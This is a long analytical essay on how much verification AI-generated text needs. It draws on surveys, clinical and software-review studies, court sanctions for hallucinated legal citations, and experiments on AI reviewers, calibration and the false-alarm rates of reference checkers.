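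Another 11 participants thought checking was someone else's job. One wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT and left the checking to another part of the team. This can be efficient if that part of the team knows the text came from ChatGPT. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 57% of employees who use AI admitted to using it in ways that weren't transparent, such as presenting its text as their own. A partner who believes a colleague wrote a memo may check it for the mistakes colleagues typically make, which don't usually include inventing a court case.

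The most worrying reason for not checking is lack of ability. Fifty-eight participants said they had trouble inspecting the AI's answers, often because they didn't know the subject. Some doubted their own judgement so much that they accepted the output by default, including one person who used AI for the high-stakes task of writing legal letters. Telling that person to check legal statements would worry them more without teaching them how to do it.

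Pressure at work may also play a part. The Melbourne survey found that employees who felt more strain also reported more complacent use of AI (r = 0.31), though strain would explain only about a tenth of the differences between people even if it were the cause. In the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while the average trust score fell from 4.5 to 4.3. The researchers suggest that people adjusted their expectations after encountering hallucinations. But lower trust in the tool doesn't show that people check it more. The students in Skitka's study also underrated their aid, and they still made mistakes by following it.

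Lee and colleagues raise an objection to matching checks to stakes. They accept that low-stakes tasks may not need critical thinking, but warn that people who save it for high-stakes tasks will lose the ability through lack of practice. The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", in which a machine does the routine work and leaves the hard cases to a person who no longer gets routine practice. The survey didn't measure anyone's skills over time, so it can't show that this is happening.

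The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't support rereading every greeting. An adviser gets better at finding and applying statutes by doing it, and rereading a greeting gives her no practice. If she fully verified a random sample of her low-stakes memos, she would keep up the skill and measure the error rate in the drafts she normally skims.

### Doctors' edits to AI-drafted replies

Many American hospitals let patients message their doctors through an online portal, and some now use AI to draft the replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts, published between 2023 and 2025. Most used simulated or anonymised messages. In the trials with real patients, clinicians used the drafts in few of their replies and nearly always had to edit them before sending.

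Those results suggest that clinicians read the drafts and rejected or changed most of them, but the number of edits alone doesn't show whether they checked the facts. The drafts were generally longer than the replies clinicians write themselves, so some edits may only have shortened them. A doctor who deletes two paragraphs of sympathy has edited the draft, even if she never compared the dose with the patient's record.

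A low edit rate is just as hard to interpret. Suppose that 10 drafts in 100 contain an error that matters. A careful doctor corrects those 10 and changes nothing else. A careless one only softens the greeting in 10 drafts. Both have an edit rate of 10%, but the careless doctor has let through all 10 errors. Lee and colleagues make the related point that someone who uses AI output without editing it may have judged it critically and decided it was good enough.

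Many of the studies measured "edit distance", or how much of the text the clinician changed. This helps show how much typing the draft saved, but it measures safety poorly. Correcting a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg removes one character, the same as deleting a stray comma. In the adviser's memo, changing the notice period from 60 days to 90 would add much less to the edit distance than rewriting the opening.

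In the trials, many clinicians felt that the drafts had reduced their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent. Both can be true, since starting from a draft may be less tiring than starting from a blank screen even if it takes as long. But clinicians' impressions don't give managers a reliable estimate of the minutes saved.

Some errors in an AI-drafted reply can be found only by checking facts outside it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Tse and colleagues of GPT-4's replies to messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17, whose parents or other representatives sometimes write on their behalf. When a representative had written the message, GPT-4 recognised this 76% of the time. Most of its replies were relevant and factually correct, and it disclosed unrequested confidential information in fewer than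 1% of cases. A doctor who read only the reply might find every medical statement correct and not notice that it was addressed to the wrong person.

The same review summarises a study by Kaur and colleagues, in which health professionals tried to tell GPT-3.5's replies from doctors' replies. They correctly identified 73% of the AI's replies but mistook half of the doctors' replies for AI. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the study used only 20 replies, but the result suggests that reviewers can't reserve their closest checks for AI text unless someone labels it.

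### Code that no person reviewed

Software companies keep better records of checking than most offices do, because they record a name and date for each step of a code change. A programmer submits the change as a "pull request", and colleagues can comment on it before anyone merges it into the shared code. If it causes trouble later, someone can submit a "revert", which undoes it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) uses such records to study a company under what the subtitle calls a "2x mandate", evidently a demand that developers use AI to double their output. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company kept up with the extra code by letting some of it skip human review, rather than by getting people to review faster.

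The study estimates that pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times their earlier level. If that figure and the review rates cover the same period, then where developers once opened 100 pull requests and people reviewed 89, they later opened 180 and people reviewed about 122. So people reviewed more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about fivefold, from 11 to 58.

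The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed almost the same. This is weak evidence about quality, because the merge rate would also have stayed high if reviewers had started approving code after a glance.

Reverts are a better measure, because each one means something went wrong. Reverts per developer rose by 40% while pull requests per developer rose by 80%, so reverts fell by about 22% as a share of pull requests. On the most favourable reading, either AI review caught about as much as the missing human reviews would have, or those reviews had never caught much.

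A steady revert rate could mean that no additional errors got through, or that many did and nobody has found them yet. A revert happens only if someone notices the fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change rather than patch it. A slow leak of customer data might go unnoticed for a year. Changes from the last months of the study had also had less time to fail than earlier ones. And if fewer people read the code when it goes in, fewer people know it well enough to recognise a fault later. A law firm that counts complaints about its memos faces the same uncertainty.

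The study also reports that AI-written pull requests were less likely to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. This figure doesn't measure how often people had to revert AI-written code.

When people did review AI-written code after the mandate, they left about 9% more comments on it than on other code, and it took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. This could mean that reviewers looked at AI-written code more closely, or that they found more to criticize. AI-written changes were also longer, with a median of 66 lines versus 41. The records show whether a colleague commented on or approved a change, but not how much of it they read.

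### Asking and watching the same people

None of these studies asked people how much they check and then recorded what the same people did. The share of employees who say they check regularly (roughly half) can't be meaningfully compared with the share of pull requests that got a human review (68%), because the two figures describe different people, tasks and standards. The contradictions in *Calibrated Trust* show that what people say about their checking can be unreliable, but they don't show how much it usually differs from what people do.

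*Calibrated Trust* suggests comparing survey answers with chat logs. Logs would help, but they could make people look more careful or less careful than they were. If the adviser asks the chatbot whether it is sure about the 60 days, the log records her question, although a second reply from the same tool verifies nothing. If she opens the statute in another window instead, she has verified the answer properly, but the log has no record of it. A count of sceptical follow-up questions would therefore make her look more careful when she asked the chatbot than when she checked the statute.

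A better test would use practice memos with planted errors. A firm could first ask its advisers which parts of a memo they always check, then see which of the errors they correct. If an adviser says she looks up every case, a single invented case that gets past her would disprove it.

The results would probably overstate how well the advisers catch errors. People tend to be more careful when they know they are being tested, and errors are rarer in real memos, which would make them harder to catch if the low-prevalence effect applies to text. So if advisers missed a fifth of the planted errors, the firm should expect them to miss at least a fifth of the errors in ordinary work.

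## Court cases and company failures

Judges can put the person who skipped a check under oath and ask how the error got into the document. Their decisions therefore describe individual failures in unusual detail, including what the person checked, what they didn't check and some of the consequences.

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from June 2023. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research when opposing an airline's attempt to have an injury claim dismissed. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that they cited at least six court decisions that didn't exist. When the judge and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Searching a legal database for the six names might have taken 12 minutes, at the two minutes each assumed earlier. The judge fined the lawyers and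 their firm $5,000, partly because they had defended the fake decisions instead of withdrawing them.

### Three rounds of AI review

The fullest account of a failed check is Judge Katherine Polk Failla's February 2026 opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*. She spent much of its 33 pages working out how false citations had got into three filings. Steven Feldman, a lawyer working on his own, represented Affable Avenue, one of several companies that a toy maker had sued over its trademark. In June 2025 he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claim. It cited 60 cases, 14 of which didn't exist. Joel MacMull, a co-defendant's lawyer, also found eight real cases that didn't contain the words Feldman had quoted from them.

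Feldman testified that he put the brief through three rounds of AI review, using vLex, a research service with some AI features, then a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then AI again. He admitted that he never fully checked the citations himself, and suggested that the AI reviews had introduced the errors. Failla didn't believe that, and concluded that AI had invented the cases and that he had never properly verified them. If the three reviews did take place, they still left 14 invented cases in the brief, and they may have made it easier for him to skip checking the citations himself.

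Looking up all 60 cases at two minutes each would have taken two hours. Feldman had given up his subscription to a legal database, so he would also have had to visit a bar association library, and he told the court he didn't have time. The trip would be hard to justify for one citation, but it adds little to the work of checking 60. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for comparing citations with court records, which may now make such a trip unnecessary.

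The two-hour search would have exposed the invented cases but not the false quotations. To find those, Feldman would have had to open each real decision and search for the quoted words, which might have taken another minute or two per case. Reading the 46 real decisions closely, at 45 minutes each, would have taken more than 34 hours, although lawyers should read every case they cite.

His later filings contained errors that were easier to miss. In his response to the judge's order to explain himself, he attributed to *Mata* a sentence that came from an article about the case. Confirming that *Mata* existed would not have exposed the error. Then, in a proposed reply brief, he cited a nonexistent decision called *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. He had meant a different *Himmelstein* case, which both sides had already cited correctly. He testified that he had checked every case for the brief, but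 that he already had a copy of the real *Himmelstein* case and so checked only the citation, not the substance. Failla found his account contradictory and concluded that AI had produced the citation.

### What the missing two hours cost

Failla entered a default judgment, which means that Affable lost without a ruling on its arguments. She will set the damages later. Affable is bound by its lawyer's mistakes and would probably have to sue him to recover the loss. Failla imposed the judgment after three faulty filings, repeated warnings and several untrue explanations, not simply for one invented case or even 14.

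In October 2026 she also ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs for the work of uncovering and reporting the false citations. According to the National Law Review (2026), the claim was for $43,086.59, with work charged at $575 an hour, and she cut the fees by 10% because Feldman had limited means. The cut came to $4,209, so the full fees must have been $42,090, or about 73 hours' work, including time spent investigating the misconduct and preparing the fee claim.

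Two hours of searching would therefore have been worthwhile if the chance of a bill like this was above 2 in 73, or about 2.7%. Even at the lowest error rate that Liu and colleagues measured, 1.23% per citation, a brief with 60 citations has a 52% chance of containing at least one bad one. The chance of getting the bill is lower, because somebody has to notice the bad citation and a judge has to respond as severely. The 2.7% threshold doesn't account for what the client lost.

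### Invented cases in a routine passage

In *Dec v. Mullin*, which a federal appeals court decided in March 2026, a former chief immigration judge represented a noncitizen who had been refused a visa waiver. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) reports that the section of her brief on the standard of review cited two nonexistent cases and included a false quotation. That section tells appeal judges how far they should defer to the decision they are reviewing, and it was the part of the brief that both sides were least likely to argue about.

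She denied using AI, and later wrote that she had copied the cases from another brief, which she could no longer find. The judges found her denial plausible, according to *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief* (Bott, 2026). AI may have invented the cases earlier, or the error may have had another origin. Either way, two searches taking about four minutes would have shown that the cases were fake.

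The judges only admonished her. They gave three reasons: the errors were unintentional, she was contrite, and the false cases supported a legal standard that nobody disputed. The last reason suggests that the errors did little harm to her argument, since she stated the law correctly even though the cases she cited for it were false. Feldman had cited more false cases, kept doing it after warnings, and gave explanations the judge didn't believe, so comparing the two outcomes doesn't show how much it mattered where in the argument the errors fell.

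A lawyer who ranks the parts of a brief by how contested they are will put the standard of review near the bottom, and will probably skim it because she has read similar paragraphs dozens of times. The government's lawyers missed the errors too, perhaps because they had no reason to attack a paragraph they agreed with. Ranking by the kind of claim works better here. A lawyer can recognize citations and quotations wherever they appear, so she can list them all and look up each one, including those in paragraphs she would otherwise skim.

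She can also reuse a check on routine text, which she can't do with one-off text. Suppose every memo on ending a contract has the same paragraph saying that notice must be in writing, with one case to support it. If she spends 45 minutes reading that case properly and uses the paragraph in 100 memos, the check takes 27 seconds per memo. If she never reads the case, any error in the paragraph goes into all 100 memos.

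The saving depends on the paragraph staying the same. An AI tool that writes each memo from scratch may word its standard paragraph differently and cite a different case each time, so an earlier check does little to verify the new version. She would do better to paste in a paragraph she has already verified and have the tool write around it.

### Fines and fees

The sums below come from the National Law Review, the ABA Journal, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025), the legal data company Vaquill, and *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

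| Case | What was wrong | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* | Fabricated citations in two briefs | $2,500 | Penalty |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free* | 21 of 23 quotations in a brief fabricated | $10,000 | Penalty |
| Bankruptcy filings by the law firm Gordon Rees | Invented cases | Over $55,000 | Fees the firm paid voluntarily |
| *LiveVideo* | Invented cases and leftover AI text in a series of motions | $85,056 | Opponents' fees and costs |
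| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | Fake cases and fabricated citations | $110,204 | Fines and fees |

The larger sums are unusual. Vaquill counted 587 American entries in Charlotin's database that involve a lawyer. Only 158 of them record a sum, and the median of those sums is $3,000. The larger sums also reflect more than the harm from false citations. In *LiveVideo*, for example, the judge was also punishing a long campaign of abusive litigation that had continued in defiance of a court order.

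At the $575 hourly rate of Feldman's opponent, a $3,000 fine equals a little over five hours of work. A lawyer who worried only about the fine would spend two hours checking only if her chance of being fined was above 38%, and few lawyers face a risk that high. Fines alone are therefore a weak reason to check. She has a much stronger reason if she also counts the client's loss, the damage to her reputation and the time that opponents and judges spend on cases that don't exist.

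Judges also adjust penalties for what lawyers do after someone finds the error. Vaquill quotes a federal appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. A firm therefore can't estimate the fine from the bad citation alone.

Even a light review would have caught the errors in some of these filings. One *LiveVideo* motion still contained the line "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". The plaintiff's lawyer had let other people file papers he hadn't reviewed. In *Jimenez-Fogarty*, the lawyer swore that she typically checks citations by hand against legal databases. The judge found it obviously false that she had done so here, because a manual check would have "instantly" exposed each bad citation.

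### Who catches the errors

MacMull sent Feldman a list of the false citations two days after the brief was filed, but opponents don't always catch such errors. In *Noland*, a California appeal in which 91% of the quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, the other side seems to have noticed only when the court raised the problem. For that reason, the judges refused to award it legal fees. In another California case, both the opposing lawyer and the trial court missed invented material, according to the ABA Journal. An adviser's client lacks the legal training all these readers had and the opponents' good reason to look for mistakes.

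Checking an opponent's brief can also produce false alarms. In *Dixon v. Cartagena*, the entertainment company Roc Nation accused a lawyer, Tyrone Blackburn, of citing material invented by AI. Blackburn replied with a list of 40 supposed misquotations in Roc Nation's own papers, partly based on a citation-checking tool. In one entry, he said that a quotation didn't appear in the Supreme Court case *Bridge*, but Roc Nation had never said it did. The quotation came from an earlier case, and Roc Nation had mentioned *Bridge* only to note its effect on that case. Reading the sentence around the citation would have shown this in under a minute. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Shows "Complete Disregard for His Ethical Obligations"* (2026) quotes the exchange and reports that the judge verified Roc Nation's citations and quotations herself.

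### Over two thousand cases and no error rate

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. His list includes warnings as well as penalties, and some cases where a party's use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) draws a gloomier conclusion from a much shorter list, writing that he was wrong to expect better technology to have largely solved the problem by now.

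Neither list can settle the disagreement, because both leave out correct filings and errors that nobody noticed. If judges mention half of all bad filings, the 2,334 cases represent about 4,700, but if they mention one in a hundred, the total is over 233,000. Nobody knows which is closer, or how many filings were correct. The lists also can't show who makes the most mistakes. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries and 64 of Lee's 100, but they may also file more AI-written papers or check them less.

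The number of cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, which fits the fall in invented citations since GPT-3.5. But some of the decline may reflect a delay in finding decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, but only 117 of its cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions seem to be from earlier quarters, and the third-quarter figure may still rise.

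The database is also likely to miss some kinds of error more than others. In *Jimenez-Fogarty*, the judge counted only citations that were completely made up. He deliberately left out real cases whose holdings the lawyer had badly misdescribed, though he called such citations grossly misleading. A judge can easily prove that a case was invented, but a misreading can look like ordinary legal argument. The database probably also undercounts errors in undisputed passages, because opponents have little reason to check them. The adviser's memo would almost certainly never appear in the database, whatever was wrong with it, because no judge would read it.

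Even so, the cases can disprove a claim that something never happens. The ABA's opinion allows less checking of some tools built for lawyers. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using one of them, Westlaw's CoCounsel. Vaquill quotes the appeal judges as warning that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

### A chatbot's mistake about an airline's policy

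The best-known case about a company-specific claim involved much less money. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the airline issuing his ticket, even if he had already travelled. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel.

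Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. It found that the airline had negligently misinformed him and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

Moffatt could have found the mistake in about a minute by following the link. The tribunal didn't expect him to, because a customer has no reason to think that one part of a company's website is more reliable than another. The airline therefore had to pay for an error that it was better placed to prevent. An employee could have compared the answer with the policy page in a few minutes. That check would have been worth more to Air Canada than to any one passenger, because the same wrong answer could go to everyone who asked.

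The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada doesn't establish that the chatbot's false answer was an AI hallucination, though people often cite it as one. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. The answer may have come from a script that an employee wrote, or from an outdated policy. The case is good evidence about who pays for a false statement of company policy, but not about how often language models make one.

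### Consultants' reports with invented sources

In 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the system it uses to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte would repay the final instalment of its fee. The government published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a GPT-4o system, and said the recommendations hadn't changed.

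Looking up all of the report's roughly 140 references at two minutes each would have taken less than five hours. Rudge became suspicious in far less time, because the report credited a law professor he knew of with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field.

In a similar case in November 2025, journalists found false citations in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The firm said it would correct the citations but stood by the plan's recommendations. In August 2026, Hom mentioned further headlines about well-known accounting firms whose human reviewers had missed invented sources. Her account confirms that this kind of failure happens, but she doesn't name the firms or say how much money was involved.

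The Australian and Canadian recommendations may well have been sound. If so, they didn't depend on the false references, just as the points in *Dec* didn't depend on the citations. But the judges in *Dec* already knew the correct standard of review. A government official who finds one invented source in a report on an unfamiliar subject can't tell which of the other findings have real evidence behind them, so she has to check the remaining references herself or pay someone else to do it.

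## AI systems that signal doubt or check other AI output

The official who found an invented source in a consultant's report would have known where to look next if the AI tool had marked the references it was likely to have got wrong. A second program could also have looked up the references before the report went out. Developers have published aims for tools that signal uncertainty, and researchers have tested AI systems as checkers. The results are mixed, which matters to anyone deciding what to leave unchecked.

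### What developers ask of their models

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for how OpenAI's models should behave. The October 2025 edition of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists ways to reduce the impact of a model's mistakes, including expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. The passage links expressing doubt to the consequences of an error, just as the usual advice links checking to those consequences.

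However, expressing uncertainty is only a default. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists it as a guideline in the February 2025 edition, and OpenAI says users and developers can override guidelines. If the maker of the adviser's drafting product has told the model to write confidently, a memo without a single "probably" is no evidence that the notice period is right.

In its equivalent document, which it calls a constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to meet high standards of honesty. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, lists "calibrated" among the qualities these standards cover. A calibrated model's statements are right about as often as their wording suggests, which would help the adviser decide how much to trust it.

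These documents describe aims, and Anthropic warns in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour may not always match them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against such documents, with other AI models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's but scored lower on regulated advice, which includes law. Both models are old. The averages also cover every kind of behaviour, so they don't show how often either model expressed doubt when it should have.

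Kim and colleagues measured this more directly by asking 12 models to judge whether academic references were genuine, then comparing each model's confidence with how often it was right. The average gap was about 4 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reader can therefore put some trust in "90% sure" when Sonnet writes it about a reference, but very little when Gemini does. The adviser can't tell from the wording which kind of tool she has, so she would have to count how often its verdicts are right.

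### Answering only above a stated confidence

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, attributes hallucination partly to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can't lower a model's score, so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore one that answers "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests the paper surveyed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented parts.

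The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, but a wrong answer now loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that has a chance p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

if it answers. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would expect to score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should decline. With a 95% chance it would expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

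The paper recommends adding thresholds to the well-known tests, because a separate test of hallucination has little influence if every major ranking still rewards guessing. It also insists that each test state its threshold and its penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, so that the same model can do well on all of them. Otherwise, a developer has to guess how cautious to make the model, and no single level of caution suits every test.

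For the adviser, the threshold depends on how much time a wrong answer would lose her relative to the time a right one would save. Suppose a right answer saves her b minutes compared with "I don't know", and a wrong one loses her c minutes. The tool should answer when its chance of being right is above c/(b + c), which corresponds to a penalty of c/b for a wrong answer. If a good citation saves 20 minutes of research, and a bad one that she doesn't check loses 600, the penalty is 30 and the threshold is about 97%.

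The threshold is lower if the adviser is going to look up every case anyway. If a lookup takes two minutes and exposes any bad citation, a good citation saves her 18 minutes and a bad one loses her two, so the tool should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 10%. She wants the tool to be cautious when she won't check its answer, and to guess freely when a check is quick and certain. A developer can't choose one level of caution that suits both. The paper calls penalties based on real harm impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the problem and the user, but the adviser can at least roughly estimate the harm in her own case.

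A chatbot told to "answer only if you are more than 90% confident" may not comply. The paper leaves open whether existing models respond to thresholds as they should, and suggests testing them by running the same questions at several thresholds. A firm could do this with a few hundred old notice-period questions it knows the answers to. The tool should answer fewer questions at a threshold of 90% than at 50%, and more than nine in ten of its answers at 90% should be right. If it answers just as many at both thresholds, the instruction had no effect.

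Even a model that followed instructions perfectly would leave some of the adviser's problems unsolved. The threshold applies to one answer, and a memo contains many. If it makes 20 independent claims, confidence in each must be about 99.5% for confidence in all of them to reach 90%, so she should ask for a threshold per claim. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because ordinary marking still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

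Some mistakes also depend on facts the model was never given. In the paper's example, a user asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Similarly, a model that has never seen the client's contract could state the 60-day rule with 99% confidence, and be right about the law, but still miss the 120-day clause.

### An AI reviewer with a false error rate

If the tool can't reliably mark its own mistakes, the adviser could give the memo to a second AI system. Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer of financial briefs also shows how the reviewer responds to a stated error rate. The main run had 540 sessions. Under the costs in the prompt, checking every line was worthwhile only when the error rate was above the 4.5% given earlier.

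In 120 of the reviews, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate. The reviewer checked everything or nothing in 96% of these. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, where skipping the check loses an expected 30 minutes and checking takes 27, it checked every line in 54% of reviews. At 10% and above, it always checked every line.

The search model behind the experiment predicts that checking will increase gradually as the error rate rises. A reviewer that switches from checking nothing to checking everything at the break-even rate is instead following Deming's rule for factories, and it lost little time by doing so. Compared with the better of those two options, looking up a single figure would have saved less than a minute per brief at a 2% error rate and about four minutes at 5%.

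The reviewer used the numbers in its prompt sensibly, which made a false number dangerous. Of the 40 briefs, 12 (30%) contained a planted error. When Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% did, it missed nine of the 12, so 22.5% of all briefs went through with a wrong figure. None did when it was told the true rate. Given the costs in the prompt, checking nothing is the right choice at a 3% error rate.

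The reviewer hadn't become worse at recognising errors. Across the three versions of the instructions that Lijo compared, it corrected the wrong figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed the error. The 16 errors it missed were all in reviews where it never looked up such a line.

The third version of the instructions repeated the false 3% but added that the reviewer should treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the figure as unverified but checked nothing. Seven of the 12 errors still got through, which isn't reliably better than nine. Lijo cites similar results from other researchers. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that earlier scores still influenced AI judges told to disregard them. In Alexopoulos and colleagues' study of code review, warning the AI about misleading information didn't restore its ability to find faults,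 but deleting the information did.

A firm that sets up an AI reviewer should leave the vendor's accuracy claims out of the prompt and include an error rate only if it has measured one. Lijo's reviewer checked every line when it was given no error rate.

When Lijo limited the number of lookups to between one and nine, the reviewer model caught 89% of planted errors in which a figure was copied from another company, leaving the same number in the brief twice. It caught only 44–67% of the other kinds, such as transposed digits or a figure from the wrong period. Lijo tested one reviewer model on one narrow task, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. He had planned to compare the detection rates for the two, but the drafting model made no natural errors.

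### Checks that can't change the decision

Lijo's reviewer had to compare two numbers, but deciding whether a check is worthwhile is harder when its value depends on what happens afterwards. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios in which they worked with an imperfect partner. At each of three steps, a model chose an action, such as delegating, testing, helping or taking over. The instructions gave the costs and the rules for how the partner behaved, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice exactly.

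In 74 scenarios, the first decision was whether to pay for a test of one of two contributors before someone replaced one of them. The test was worth its price in 42 scenarios but not in the other 32. Six of the seven models repeatedly bought tests that weren't worth it. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 26 of the 32 scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29. In one scenario, six models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced their expected losses by about 0.05.

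Of the 108 unneeded tests, 61 would have been worthless even if they had been free, because no result could have changed what the model should do next. Offices also run checks like this. If a second lawyer will read the memo whatever the AI reviewer finds, and would catch the same errors, the AI review only adds delay.

The models responded to evidence. In one scenario, the cheapest choice was a basic contract after the partner succeeded and a contract with performance incentives after it failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but bought too much protection both times, choosing the performance contract after a success and an even safer, guaranteed one after a failure.

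GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly at all three steps in 314 of the 324 scenarios (96.9%), so the fault isn't inherent to language models. The other models did so in 56.5% to 81.5% of scenarios. The scenarios stated every relevant probability, but an adviser who asks a tool to decide how much checking her memo needs can't supply most of those numbers, and the tool may just recommend more checks.

Checking too much usually does less harm than checking too little, as the search model also suggests, but extra AI checks can still do harm. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of having AI systems review other AI systems' output on tasks such as mathematics and programming. A single review multiplied the time by up to 28.9 and the price by up to 53.2. More expensive reviews weren't reliably better, and some lowered accuracy because redundant checks produced conflicting verdicts.

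Choosing where to check gave better value. In chains of AI steps, errors at the last step did the most damage because no later step could correct them. Errors at the first step were the next most damaging, because a misread instruction affected everything after it. Later steps often repaired mistakes in the middle. With reviews placed by these rules, accuracy was 18.3% higher on average than with no reviews. For a memo that an AI tool builds in stages, this suggests checking whether the tool interpreted the client's question correctly, and then the finished text, before its notes.

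### When most alarms are false

Automatic checkers also make mistakes, and the effect of those mistakes depends on how rare real errors are. The organisers of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, ran a reference checker on submitted papers and rejected those with confirmed hallucinations. They also reported a significant rate of false alarms.

Kim and colleagues measured how often such checkers catch bad references (d, the detection rate) and how often they flag good ones (f, the false-alarm rate). If a share π of all references is bad, the share of alarms that are genuine is

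πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

More than half the references in their test were bad, which makes any checker's alarms look trustworthy. They consider about 2% a realistic rate for a conference. At that rate, 1,000 references would include 20 bad ones and 980 good ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which detected 91.6% of the bad references in the test and wrongly flagged 16.1% of the good ones, would catch about 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 158 of the 980. About nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

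The table applies the same calculation to some of the other checkers.

| Checker | Bad references caught, of 20 | Good references flagged, of 980 | Genuine share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 158 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 19 | 468 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 3% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 36 | 35% |

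The last row is a best case, because Kim and colleagues wrote bibtex-updater while they were designing the test. The program compares references with databases using fixed rules and passes only those it can't settle to the AI model. Even this combination raises about two false alarms for every genuine one. At an error rate of 2%, a checker as sensitive as Sonnet would need a false-alarm rate below 1.9% for half its alarms to be genuine. The lowest rate in the main comparison was 3.7%.

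Kim and colleagues conclude that the false-alarm rate limits where anyone can use these tools. That is fair for a conference, where reviewers have little time and every alarm is an accusation against a named author, but the adviser's position is different. Suppose, as before, that she takes two minutes to look up a reference and that a bad one wastes 600 minutes of her time. Checking Sonnet's 176 alarms takes her 352 minutes, and Sonnet misses about 1.7 bad references. Checking Gemini's 59 alarms takes only 117 minutes, but Gemini misses about 10.5 bad references, which would waste 6,300 minutes. Gemini is therefore a much worse choice for her, even though its alarms are more often correct.

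Looking up all 1,000 herself would take 2,000 minutes. That is about 1,650 minutes more than following up Sonnet's alarms, and it would catch 1.7 more bad references, so each extra catch would take roughly 980 minutes. She can let the checker choose what she looks up unless a bad reference would lose her more time than that, in which case she should look up everything. This calculation assumes that her lookups catch every error and that the mix of errors in the test is realistic, though Kim and colleagues deliberately included similar numbers of each kind.

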